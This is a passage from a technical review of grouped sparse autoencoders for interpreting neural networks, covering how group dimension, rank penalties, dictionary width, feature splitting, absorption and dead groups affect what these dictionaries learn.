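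For the Grassmannian BSF, the shortest description came at $b$ between 2 and 4, and the optimal $b$ fell as $G$ grew. Fel and colleagues note that a wider dictionary can already cover a feature with several small groups. The grid may also contribute to this shift, since it has no values of $b$ above 4 at the largest $G$. For the Vanilla BSF, the optimal $b$ was between 1 and 3, so in some settings the flat dictionary ($b = 1$) gave the shortest description. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest groups, but its residual took more bits to encode.

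The minima are shallow, so neighboring values of $b$ give almost equal description lengths. Fel and colleagues therefore trust the finding that moderate groups need fewer bits, but not any single value of $b$. The criterion is useful for ruling out very large groups, but it gives little reason to prefer 3 over 2 or 4.

### How many dimensions a group uses

The same researchers also examined how many of its available dimensions each trained group uses. Their main measure is the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a group's codes, it is 1 if they all lie on one line and $b$ if they spread evenly over all $b$ dimensions. The mean stable rank settled between 2 and 4 even when groups had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's features are, on average, roughly three-dimensional.

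The number of dimensions a group uses depends on the measure. Stable rank measures every direction relative to the strongest one, so weaker directions add little. Singular values in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 give a stable rank of $11/9 \approx 1.2$, although the codes occupy three dimensions. Effective rank, which Fel and colleagues compute from the entropy of the spectrum, gives weaker directions more weight. Vanilla and Grassmannian groups with $b = 16$ had an effective rank of about 10.

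One group from InceptionV1, an older image classifier, shows why the weaker directions can matter. The group responds to curves, and its code changes with their orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the group's contribution traces loops in several planes at once. The three strongest planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, so capturing 89% takes six dimensions, even though a single angle generates the whole shape. A group of dimension 3 could capture about 68% if the variance in each plane divides evenly between its two directions.

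The average also differs between networks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean stable rank of about 5.3 at $b = 16$ for MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. Most of the paper's experiments nevertheless use $b = 3$, with 21 active groups to match a flat SAE with 63 active latents.

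### A generous dimension with a penalty on rank

Dalili and Mahdavi give every group more dimensions than most features should need and let training remove the surplus. In an active group $g$, the encoder and decoder together apply the linear map $W_g D_g$ to the activation. SASA adds to its loss

$$\lambda_{\dim} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|W_g D_g\|_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the group reproduces one direction, and a direction with singular value zero no longer contributes. The penalty acts on the product because SASA fixes the length of every decoder direction, so the decoder alone cannot shrink.

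A simple case shows how the penalty lowers the rank. Suppose that one group is always active and that the activation has variance $v$ along some direction. If the group reproduces that direction with strength $s$, the direction adds $v(1-s)^2 + \lambda_{\dim}s$ to the loss. The minimum lies at

$$s = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\dim}}{2v}\right).$$

With $\lambda_{\dim} = 1$, a direction of variance 5 keeps 90% of its strength and a direction of variance 1 keeps half. Directions with variance 0.5 or less disappear. The penalty removes weak directions but also shrinks the strong ones, much as the soft threshold shrinks group norms.

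The cutoff also depends on how often a group is active, because the squared error is an average over all inputs, while the penalty applies to every group in full. For a group active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $pv$ replaces $v$ in the formula, so a rare feature can lose dimensions that a common feature of the same shape would keep.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of eight out of 128 features, which had one to eight dimensions each. SASA had 128 groups of dimension 10, of which eight were active. A group's effective rank was the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up 90% of the sum of all the squares, which differs from Fel and colleagues' measure of the same name. The penalty lowered the mean effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups that represented one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for groups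 that represented eight-dimensional ones. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%.

The penalty adjusts rank in the right direction but does not recover the true dimension. A group for a one-dimensional feature still had a rank of about four. The method also requires choosing a coefficient instead of $b$, and this coefficient was 300 in this test and 0.5 on GPT-2.

### What smaller groups do to absorption

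The true dimensions are unknown on GPT-2, so Dalili and Mahdavi varied $b$ and measured absorption. Absorption occurs when a feature is present but its main units are weak or inactive, and other units represent it instead. For example, a weekday group might stay inactive on "Tuesday" because a separate unit for Tuesday represents that token, so someone relying on the weekday group would miss every Tuesday.

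Mean family absorption measures how much other units contribute where a concept family's main units fall short, averaged over ten families such as weekdays, colors and languages. For each family, a trained linear probe finds a direction in activation space that indicates membership. The family's main units are then selected, and every unit's output is projected onto that direction.

With 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates, reducing the group dimension $b$ from 6 to 2 raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. The change also tripled the number of groups to 12,288 and the number of active groups to 60, so the smaller dimension may not account for all of the increase.

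They also tried four values of $b$ in smaller dictionaries with 12,288 directions. First-letter absorption is the same kind of measure, applied to features such as "starts with S". Member prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that identifies the family member from up to 24 coordinates. The results for 120 active coordinates were as follows.

| $b$ | Groups | Active groups | Next-token score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member prediction |
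|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,144 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 1,536 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

The best $b$ is 2 for the next-token score and first-letter absorption, 4 or 6 for member prediction, and 8 for family absorption. The best $b$ for family absorption also changes with sparsity. At 240 active coordinates, absorption was 36.6% with $b = 6$ and 50.5% with $b = 8$. First-letter absorption may behave differently from family absorption because its benchmark scores single coordinates, even in SASA, while the family version scores whole groups.

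Low absorption alone is not enough to justify a choice of $b$, because a large enough group avoids absorption trivially. A dictionary with one group covering all 768 dimensions would have no absorption, since there would be no other group to take over part of a feature.

### Several features in one group

Spare dimensions in a large group can also fill up with unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that when they used groups of dimension 3 on their artificial data, one group sometimes represented three of the straight-line features.

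Reconstruction error does not discourage such merging. Three perpendicular lines fit exactly into a three-dimensional group, with one coordinate for each. When two of them occur together, they use one active group instead of two, which leaves room for another feature. SASA's penalty does not discourage merging either. Combining two groups with maps $A$ and $B$ into one with map $A + B$ cannot increase the penalty, because $\|A + B\|_* \le \|A\|_* + \|B\|_*$.

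Merging makes the group norm ambiguous, since a large norm no longer indicates which feature is present. It also makes stable rank harder to interpret, because three independent one-dimensional features of equal strength give a group a stable rank of 3, the same as a feature spread evenly over a sphere. The average stable rank of about 3 on DINOv3 could therefore include groups that hold several simpler features. A test of irreducibility, like the one Engels and colleagues applied to the weekday circle, could distinguish the two cases.

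In a real model, it can be hard to tell whether a group has merged several features. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region of the six-dimensional code. The group may represent a single feature for expressions of time, or four related features that share the group.

Jerpelea and Ananthram found a clearer case in crosscoders, dictionaries for comparing two models that compute one shared code from both models' activations and reconstruct each model's activation with a separate decoder. In their artificial test, 64 features occurred in both models, 32 only in model A and 32 only in model B. The group version often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B in the same group. This is possible because A's decoder can use some of the group's coordinates and B's decoder the rest. A flat latent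 gives both decoders the same number, so it could represent such a pair only if both features always had the same strength. The researchers made these collisions much rarer by reserving some groups for A and others for B.

### Why mixing group sizes failed

If features differ in dimension, an obvious remedy is to give the dictionary groups of different sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this with 128 groups of dimension 1, 38 of dimension 2 and 90 of dimension 3. They hoped that training would sort the lines into small groups and the curved features into larger ones. They tried four selection rules, and all four failed:

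- Selecting the groups with the largest norms favored dimension 3. Most of the lines ended up in three-dimensional groups, and the curved features collapsed.
- Dividing each norm by $\sqrt{b}$ before selection had the opposite effect and favored dimension 1 too strongly.
- Subtracting a tunable cost $\lambda b$ from each norm, in the spirit of description length, also failed to sort the features.
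- Replacing TopK with a JumpReLU, which keeps every group whose norm exceeds a threshold, and penalizing the number of active groups did not help either. They had suspected that TopK was incompatible with their loss terms.

Random noise is enough to explain why the largest norms favor large groups. If an activation has independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, its projection onto a random $b$-dimensional subspace has an expected norm of

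$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{b+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{b}{2}\right)},$$

which is 0.80 for $b = 1$, 1.25 for $b = 2$ and 1.60 for $b = 3$. A three-dimensional group thus has twice the expected norm of a one-dimensional group before either has learned anything. With the mixture above and four active groups, the three-dimensional groups would receive about 77% of the selections at the start of training, although they make up only 35% of the groups. Reconstruction error trains only the selected groups, so this early advantage reinforces itself.

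Dividing by $\sqrt{b}$ corrects the average size of the noise but not its spread. The norm of a one-dimensional projection varies more relative to its average than that of a higher-dimensional one, and TopK selects only the largest scores. After the division, noise alone gives a score above 2 in 4.6% of cases for $b = 1$ and 0.7% for $b = 3$. One-dimensional groups, half of the total, would now receive about 88% of the initial selections.

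The division also penalizes large groups on the features that need them. Suppose a feature's values have length $t$ and are spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions. The three-dimensional group that holds the feature always scores $t/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58t$. A one-dimensional group whose direction lies in the same subspace scores higher on 42% of the inputs. With three such one-dimensional groups at right angles, at least one matches or exceeds the three-dimensional group's score on every input.

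A penalty that grows with $b$ has better theoretical support. Fel and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive a penalty for activating a group, which includes the logarithm of the volume of the group's possible codes. If codes can be up to 10 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise, this logarithm is 3.0, 5.7 and 8.3 for dimensions 1, 2 and 3, so it grows almost in proportion to $b$. However, Fel and colleagues compare their penalty with half the squared norm, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram subtract theirs from the norm itself.

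A better score might still not be enough. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the mixed dictionary would have a lower loss than one with equal groups if every feature were in a suitable group, even though it has only 474 directions instead of 768. Training does not find this arrangement. They attribute this to each feature settling in a group during the first few epochs, after which moving it would raise the loss for a long stretch of training.

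When a three-dimensional group has learned a line, it already reconstructs that line well, so a one-dimensional group gains nothing by learning it too. If both groups respond to the line while it moves from the larger group to the smaller one, they take up two of the four active places. The benefit comes only after the three-dimensional group has replaced the line with a curved feature. Gradient descent follows the immediate slope of the loss, so it does not make this change.

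SASA's rank penalty avoids moving a feature to another group, since it can remove dimensions from the group the feature already occupies. For groups of fixed but different sizes, Jerpelea and Ananthram think training may need a direct intervention in how groups compete for features, but they do not specify how it would work.

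## Choosing the number of groups, and why features split between them

A dictionary needs at least one group for every feature it should hold, and nobody knows how many features a real network has. If the number of groups, $G$, is very large, the spare groups could learn rarer features, but they can also learn parts of features that already have a group. Flat SAEs have the same problem, and most of the theory about it concerns them.

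### How many units one feature needs

In a flat SAE, the covering bound of Dalili and Mahdavi limits how few latents $N$ can reconstruct a $d_i$-dimensional feature to within an error of $\varepsilon$ when at most $k < d_i$ of them can be active for it. In full, the bound is

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d_i$, on $k$ and on how much of the sphere of radius $t$ the feature's values fill.

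The bound follows from comparing areas. Any $k$ latents span a subspace of dimension at most $k$, and the points on the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d_i-k}$. $N$ latents give at most $kN^k$ such subspaces, and their bands together must cover all the feature's values.

Suppose a three-dimensional feature covers the whole sphere, and each point must be reconstructed to within 10% using one active latent. One direction with a signed coefficient covers two opposite caps that together make up 0.5% of the sphere, so covering all of it takes at least 200 directions. If three latents can be active at once, three perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly.

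The same proof extends to groups, although Dalili and Mahdavi do not state this version. The span of $k$ groups has dimension at most $kb$, so for $kb < d_i$ the number of groups grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d_i-kb)/k}$. One group is enough once $b \ge d_i$. If only one group can be active, a tenfold reduction in error multiplies the bound by 10 for a three-dimensional feature and groups of dimension 2, and by 1,000 for a six-dimensional feature and groups of dimension 3.

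The bound is weaker when other features are present. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it by adding two terms to $\varepsilon$, one for noise and one for interference. The interference term is $t$ times the number of active features times the largest overlap between two features. With 20 active features and an overlap of 0.087, the minimum for a dictionary of SASA's size on GPT-2, this term is $1.7t$, which exceeds the length of the feature, so the extended bound is uninformative in this case.

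The effect of the budget is easier to see in Dalili and Mahdavi's artificial data with 256 features. They also trained flat TopK SAEs on these data and counted the latents that made up 90% of the SAE's contribution inside each feature's subspace. With 64 active latents, the count was about 8 for four-dimensional features and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. Halving the budget left the first count at 8 but raised the second to 647, and the variance explained inside the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 93% to 47%. SASA needed only about one or two groups at the same budgets. Some of the 647 latents may belong mainly to other features, since the count includes every latent whose output projects onto the subspace. The direction of the change agrees with Fel and colleagues' argument that, under a tight budget, the optimal flat code covers a feature region by region.

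### Latents that pile up on common features

An SAE with a limited number of latents also has to divide them among features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat this as a capacity allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, using a model that Ari Brill developed for neural networks in general.

Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and that the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. If each latent serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

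$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n$ latents. Neither condition holds exactly in a real SAE, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. The best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. Suppose instead that every feature is a manifold whose loss keeps falling as $n^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which requires

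$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger.

| | Features that receive latents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

When $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. One manifold can cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small $\beta$ and every other feature a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents for the manifold.

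Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of real manifolds. Michaud and colleagues measured $L(n)$ by training SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, the loss fell slowly. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ about 0.05. When the length of the points varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about $2d_i$ latents, enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. Points on the weekday and month circles found in language models also vary in length, which Michaud and colleagues regard as the best argument that manifolds do little harm to real SAEs.

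The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU latent is active when its score exceeds a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, the threshold selects an arc of fixed width, so narrow arcs can tile the circle. If the radius varies fourfold, the same threshold selects a wide arc for long activations and possibly nothing for short ones. TopK ranks the scores, and doubling an activation's length doesn't change the ranking, so the plateau might not occur under TopK. Michaud and colleagues found it with ReLU and JumpReLU, which both use thresholds.

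The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the latents' firing frequencies fell as power laws of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so exponents below 1 would make $\alpha$ negative. Tiling and absorption may also make the latents' frequencies differ from those of the features. A second estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues call it highly speculative.

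They also looked for tiling directly. Latents that tile a small manifold should have nearly parallel neighbors, but most latents in Gemma Scope did not. In some of its SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbors were dead. An SAE trained on the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more near-parallel pairs, which could be tiles or duplicates. We don't yet know which regime real SAEs are in.

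### What the model suggests for groups

Michaud and colleagues did not apply their model to groups, so what follows is an inference. A group with $b \ge d_i$ can represent a whole manifold, so the loss $L_i$ should drop sharply with the first group and then stay level. Manifolds would then behave like single directions in the model, and additional groups would go to rarer features. For features with $d_i > b$, the loss would keep falling after the first group, and common features could again accumulate groups. The curve feature in InceptionV1 would be an example at $b = 3$, since it needs six dimensions for 89% of its variance.

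Groups also have a disadvantage in this model. A group dictionary with the same number of directions as a flat SAE has only $1/b$ as many units, so if all features were one-dimensional, it would find only $1/b$ as many of them. At $b = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the features it missed would occur $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times as often in total as those the flat SAE missed. Widening the dictionary until it has as many groups as the flat SAE has latents would remove this disadvantage but require six times as many parameters.

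All this assumes that training finds the best allocation. A theorem supports that allocation in the simplest case, and experiments show training missing it.

### When one group is provably best

Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem on SASA assumes that the data contain a single feature, whose values spread evenly over a full sphere of radius $t$ in $d_i \ge 2$ dimensions. It also assumes that only one group can be active, that the group dimension is at least $d_i$, and that the rank penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/d_i$. Then, at every global minimum of the loss, the same group is used for almost every activation, and its directions span the whole feature subspace. The rank penalty shrinks the reconstruction as it does for any always-active group with variance $v = t^2/d_i$ in each direction.

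The rank penalty rules out splitting. Without it, two groups that both contain the feature's subspace could divide the sphere between them in any way and still reconstruct every point perfectly. The penalty applies to each group's full map $W_gD_g$, regardless of how many activations the group handles, so a second group increases the penalty without reducing the error.

For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, the lowest loss with one group is 0.19. If one group takes the points closer to the horizontal axis and another takes the rest, the lowest loss rises to 0.33. In a flat SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty, by contrast, an extra direction lowers the loss.

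### Ten runs on the Manifold Zoo

Fel and colleagues call their artificial data set of 128 features the Manifold Zoo. The features include line segments, circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius bands, Swiss rolls and helices. Each occupies at most three dimensions. Together they need roughly 240 dimensions, but the space has only 128, so they have to overlap.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained Grassmannian BSFs on their own version with settings that should have been ideal. Each dictionary had 256 groups, two for every feature. The group dimension of 3 matched that of the largest features, and the four active groups matched the four features in each input. They trained ten dictionaries that differed only in random seed and counted how many groups each feature needed for $R^2$ to exceed 0.8.

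Each feature needed one group, two groups, or more than eight, which counted as a failure. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always had a good group of their own, while the other shapes had one only in some runs. Every feature fitted into a single group in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to recover. Groups from different runs mostly matched one to one, except those for features that tended to split.

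Correlations between features did not cause the splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the study on data in which some features tended to occur together, and features split about as much as before. The best single group's average recovery stayed at 0.77. Scores for two methods that regroup the latents of a trained flat SAE fell from 0.65 to 0.59 and from 0.60 to 0.41, because these methods rely on which latents fire together.

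Changing the number of groups did not stop features from splitting either. They split both with 128 groups, exactly one per feature, and with 512, so neither a shortage nor a surplus of groups can alone explain both results.

Raising $k$, the number of active groups, from 4 to 6 and then to 8 made recovery worse, and at 8 no feature fitted into a single group. With eight active groups for four features, two groups can share each feature and be active together without displacing any others. In real networks, nobody knows how many features an activation contains, and a larger $k$ always improves reconstruction, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error may lead to more splitting.

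### How a split forms

When a feature split, it was almost always between two groups, which ended up nearly perpendicular. On a helix or a Swiss roll, each group captured some of the directions in which the feature varies, and their sum reconstructed the full shape. This differs from tiling in a flat SAE, where each latent covers a different region of the manifold.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs through training. Both groups began to respond to the feature at about the third epoch (pass through the data). Their subspaces grew more similar until the overlap reached about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

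Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both groups first learn the directions in which the feature varies most. Each group then receives gradient only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. Once each group covers variation that the other misses, removing either would raise the error.

A simplified case shows why such a pair can last. Suppose a feature is a circle of radius 1 with coordinates $u$ and $v$, and only one group can be active for it. Group A contains the $u$ direction and group B the $v$ direction. A is active when $|u| > |v|$ and B otherwise, so together they explain 82% of the variance. A could represent the whole circle by turning a spare direction toward $v$. But a spare direction perpendicular to the circle's plane has a code of zero, and the missing part of the reconstruction gives it no gradient. A slight tilt toward $v$ would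 produce some gradient, but A is active only where $|v|$ is small. Those inputs carry 18% of the variance along $v$, and B is active for the rest. Other features also produce gradients on A's spare direction, and it may come to represent one of them first.

The splitting is only partly explained. Two perpendicular parts of a feature reconstruct it best when both groups are active, but with $k = 4$, using a second group for one feature leaves one fewer for the others. The pairs were active together more often than chance, though not very often. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tested whether the auxiliary loss for unselected groups or a gradual change in $k$ during training caused the splitting, and found that neither contributed much.

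### Why the theorem and the experiments are compatible

The theorem describes the global minimum of SASA's loss for one feature and one active group. Each Manifold Zoo input contains four features, and they overlap, so a group's score includes interference from other features. The Grassmannian BSF also has no rank penalty, the term that discourages splitting in the theorem.

Training may also miss the minimum of the loss. The ten runs suggest that this is at least part of the problem, because the same feature was whole in one run and split in another on identical data. However, the split dictionaries might not have a higher loss, because when features overlap, a dictionary with one group per feature also makes errors, and some splits might reduce them. Comparing the final losses of runs in which a given feature did and did not split would help to show whether splitting raises the loss. Training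 SASA on the Manifold Zoo with and without its rank penalty would show whether the penalty prevents splitting when several features are active.

### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram designed a selection rule, Tournament Top-K, based on how pairs develop. It makes overlapping groups compete until one holds the whole feature. The rule relies on an overlap score $\Omega$, which compares only the directions that two groups actually use.

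1. Training uses ordinary TopK selection for about 16 epochs, so that groups can begin to specialize.
2. After that, the rule ranks the groups by norm for every input and accepts the strongest.
3. It goes down the ranking. If the next group has $\Omega > 0.1$ with a group already accepted, the rule skips it and credits the accepted group with a win. Otherwise it accepts the group.
4. It stops when it has accepted $k$ groups.
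5. If $\Omega$ between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins becomes the permanent winner. From then on, the rule excludes the other whenever the two compete.

Suppose $k = 3$ and groups A, B, C and D have norms of 5, 4, 3.5 and 3. Ordinary TopK selects A, B and C. If A and B have an overlap of 0.2 and no other pair exceeds 0.1, Tournament Top-K accepts A, skips B, and then accepts C and D. If B has the larger norm on another input, the rule skips A instead.

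Because the alternation prevents A and B from being active together, each has to reconstruct the whole feature on the inputs where it wins. Both therefore learn the same subspace, and their overlap rises past 0.5, a level that pairs do not reach under ordinary training. The rule can then drop one of them without losing part of the feature. If A and B represent different features, keeping them apart does not make them more alike. Their overlap usually falls below 0.1, and they stop competing.

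A single threshold would not work as well because many pairs of groups that overlap early in training later settle on different features, and at first they look the same as pairs that are about to split one feature. Only about a third of the pairs flagged at the 0.1 threshold are true splits, so a permanent decision at that point would often remove a useful group. Jerpelea and Ananthram also considered penalizing similarity between all pairs, as an existing method for flat SAEs does, but found that this required too much computation and was too strict early in training.

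On the correlated version of the Manifold Zoo, the new rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90, removing more than half of the failures. The test used artificial features with random orientations, which rarely overlap much by chance. In a real network, two distinct features might share directions and still occur together, and the rule would then suppress one of them whenever both were present. Checking overlaps between pairs of groups also adds computation to training. Chang and Krutsylo try a remedy that does not depend on overlap. They use labeled objects in images to link each annotated region to a group during training, which encourages the group to represent the whole concept.

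### Splitting in real networks

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used groups of dimension 3 with 64 active. They tested whether a group affects what the network does by removing its contribution. Most features were spread over several groups, and the effect appeared only when they removed quite a few groups at once.

SASA's dictionary for Mistral-7B also splits features. Dalili and Mahdavi found eight groups that respond selectively to month names, compared with 77 latents in a published flat SAE. Two of the eight groups accounted for 67% of the total group norm on those names, while the 12 main latents of the flat SAE accounted for 28% of its activity. The grouped dictionary therefore split month names less, but the flat SAE had twice as many directions and several times as many active coordinates.

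A feature can be split between two groups even when the groups overlap very little. Among the 500 most active groups of a SASA dictionary on GPT-2, the largest cosine between two groups' main directions had a median of 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Random subspaces of four or five dimensions would give a similar median. But the split pairs in the Manifold Zoo also ended up nearly perpendicular, so this measurement could not distinguish them from groups for unrelated features. A better check would look for groups that respond to the same inputs.

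Absorption is a rough indication of how splitting changes with width. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with groups of dimension 6 at three sizes, and compared it with three kinds of flat SAE that had the same numbers of directions and active coordinates. Each cell below gives the mean family absorption for SASA, then the lowest value among the flat SAEs.

| Groups | 10 active | 20 active | 40 active |
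|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.5% / 43.4% | 25.5% / 49.7% | 36.6% / 59.1% |
| 4,096 | 5.5% / 32.0% | 23.9% / 46.4% | 45.7% / 54.3% |
| 8,192 | 13.7% / 29.1% | 31.5% / 49.6% | 58.1% / 58.6% |

SASA's advantage shrinks at every sparsity as the dictionary grows. With 40 active groups, it falls from 22.5 percentage points to 0.5, which is well within the variation between seeds. SASA's absorption also rises steeply with the number of active groups, which resembles the harm from a larger $k$ in the Manifold Zoo. In the dictionary with 4,096 groups and 40 active, the main groups for a family were all inactive while another group was active in their place in only 0.8% of cases. Most of the 45.7% absorption must therefore come from other groups that were active alongside the main ones, as happens when a feature splits between groups.

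Reconstruction on DINOv3 follows the same trend. In Fel and colleagues' sweep, groups had their largest advantage over single directions in the narrowest dictionaries. The advantage shrank as $G$ grew in all three BSF variants, because several small units can cover one feature in a wider dictionary.

Fel and colleagues also mapped where each unit was active across an image and measured how abruptly the maps changed between neighboring patches. Group maps were smoother than those of single directions, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew. With 32,768 units and 64 active, maps for groups of dimension 4 were about five times as smooth. A wider dictionary can thus lose most of its advantage in reconstruction and still give units that follow coherent parts of a scene, so reconstruction alone is a poor guide to choosing $G$ or $b$.

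## Dead groups and groups that collapse to fewer dimensions

A dead group takes up memory and computation but contributes to no reconstruction, so a wide dictionary is useful only if training keeps its groups in use. A live group can also partially collapse, so that its codes vary in fewer dimensions than its feature does. Most evidence about death comes from flat SAEs, where dead latents become common at large sizes. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when training used no countermeasures. They also cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

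### How a group dies

Under TopK, a group dies in four steps:

1. On every token in a batch, at least $k$ other groups have larger norms, so the selection rule sets the group's code to zero.
2. The squared error therefore gives the group no gradient.
3. The update improves the groups that were active and leaves this one almost unchanged.
4. In the next batch, the group competes with its old weights against groups that now fit the data better.

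A dead group can become active again only if its competitors' norms fall or an unusual input favors it. All $b$ directions in a group lose their gradient together, whereas latents in a flat SAE die individually. One dead group in SASA's GPT-2 dictionary leaves 9,216 weights idle (six encoder and six decoder directions of 768 numbers each). A live group, however, trains all six directions, including those too weak to be selected on their own.

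Selection by norm also makes small handicaps more harmful. Suppose activations behave like Gaussian noise and 0.49% of units are active, as in SASA. A flat latent whose signed scores are 20% too small becomes active about 11 times less often than its competitors. A group of dimension 6 with the same handicap becomes active about 83 times less often. The norm of six noisy coordinates varies less, relative to its average, than the size of one coordinate, so fewer inputs lift a weak group over the threshold.

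### How often a group learns

If $k$ of $G$ groups are active on each token, the average group is active on a fraction $k/G$ of tokens. With 20 of 4,096 groups active, this is 0.49%, or 40 activations per group in a batch of 8,192 tokens. With 20 of a million groups active, it is 0.002%, or about 0.16 activations per group in the same batch. Even if activations were spread evenly at random, only about 15% of the million groups would receive a gradient in any one step. A group for a feature one hundredth as frequent as the average would be active about once in 600 steps. Bringing the average back to 40 activations per group would take a batch of 2 million tokens.

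Some flat SAEs already have dead latents at activation rates similar to SASA's. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store images as functions of pixel position, reports that dead latents appear with 4,096 or more latents and 16 or fewer active at a time, an average activation rate of at most 0.39%. With 32 of 4,096 active, at least 85% of the latents remained in use at every layer. However, Gao and colleagues kept 93% of 16 million latents alive at a far lower average rate, so a low rate does not make death inevitable.

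Longer training only partly compensates for width. For flat SAEs on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of latents. At fixed $k$, a tenfold wider SAE therefore trains each latent on about 40% as many tokens. They note that this trend must eventually break, because the signal per latent would otherwise approach zero.

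Long gaps between gradients also cause problems with Adam, which updates each weight using running averages of past gradients. With the usual settings, which SASA also uses, a single gradient after a long gap moves a weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. Only a tenth of that movement occurs in the step that produced the gradient. The rest follows over the next few dozen steps, when the group may be inactive and receive no new gradients to correct it.

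### Activations that occupy few directions

Transformer attention outputs favor some directions over others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the activations passed from layer to layer, which SASA uses. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

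The researchers therefore changed the initialization. They computed the directions in which the activations vary most, projected the random decoder directions onto the subspace spanned by the strongest ones, and set the encoder to the transpose of the result. This reduced dead latents and improved reconstruction for dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, but at the largest sizes it still left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did. Reducing the share of dead latents at one million from 87% to below 1% required adding SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates only weights with a nonzero gradient.

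Wang and colleagues do not explain how low rank causes latents to die. It may create a handicap like the 20% one above. If the activations filled 60% of the dimensions evenly and had no variance in the others, a random direction would have about 77% of its length inside the active subspace. Latents that win early turn toward that subspace, which can raise their scores by up to 29%, while latents that have not yet won keep their original scores.

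The experiments covered only flat units, so applying their results to groups is an inference. A group of random directions loses the same share of its norm as a flat unit does, and selecting groups by norm increases the effect of that loss, so groups may be at least as vulnerable. The initialization should transfer easily. A trainer would project every direction onto the active subspace and, for a Grassmannian BSF, make each group's directions orthonormal again. SparseAdam also suits the BSFs, since all of a group's directions receive gradients in the same steps. But SASA's rank penalty gives every group a gradient at every step, so SparseAdam would have no weights to skip.

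### Activations with a large mean

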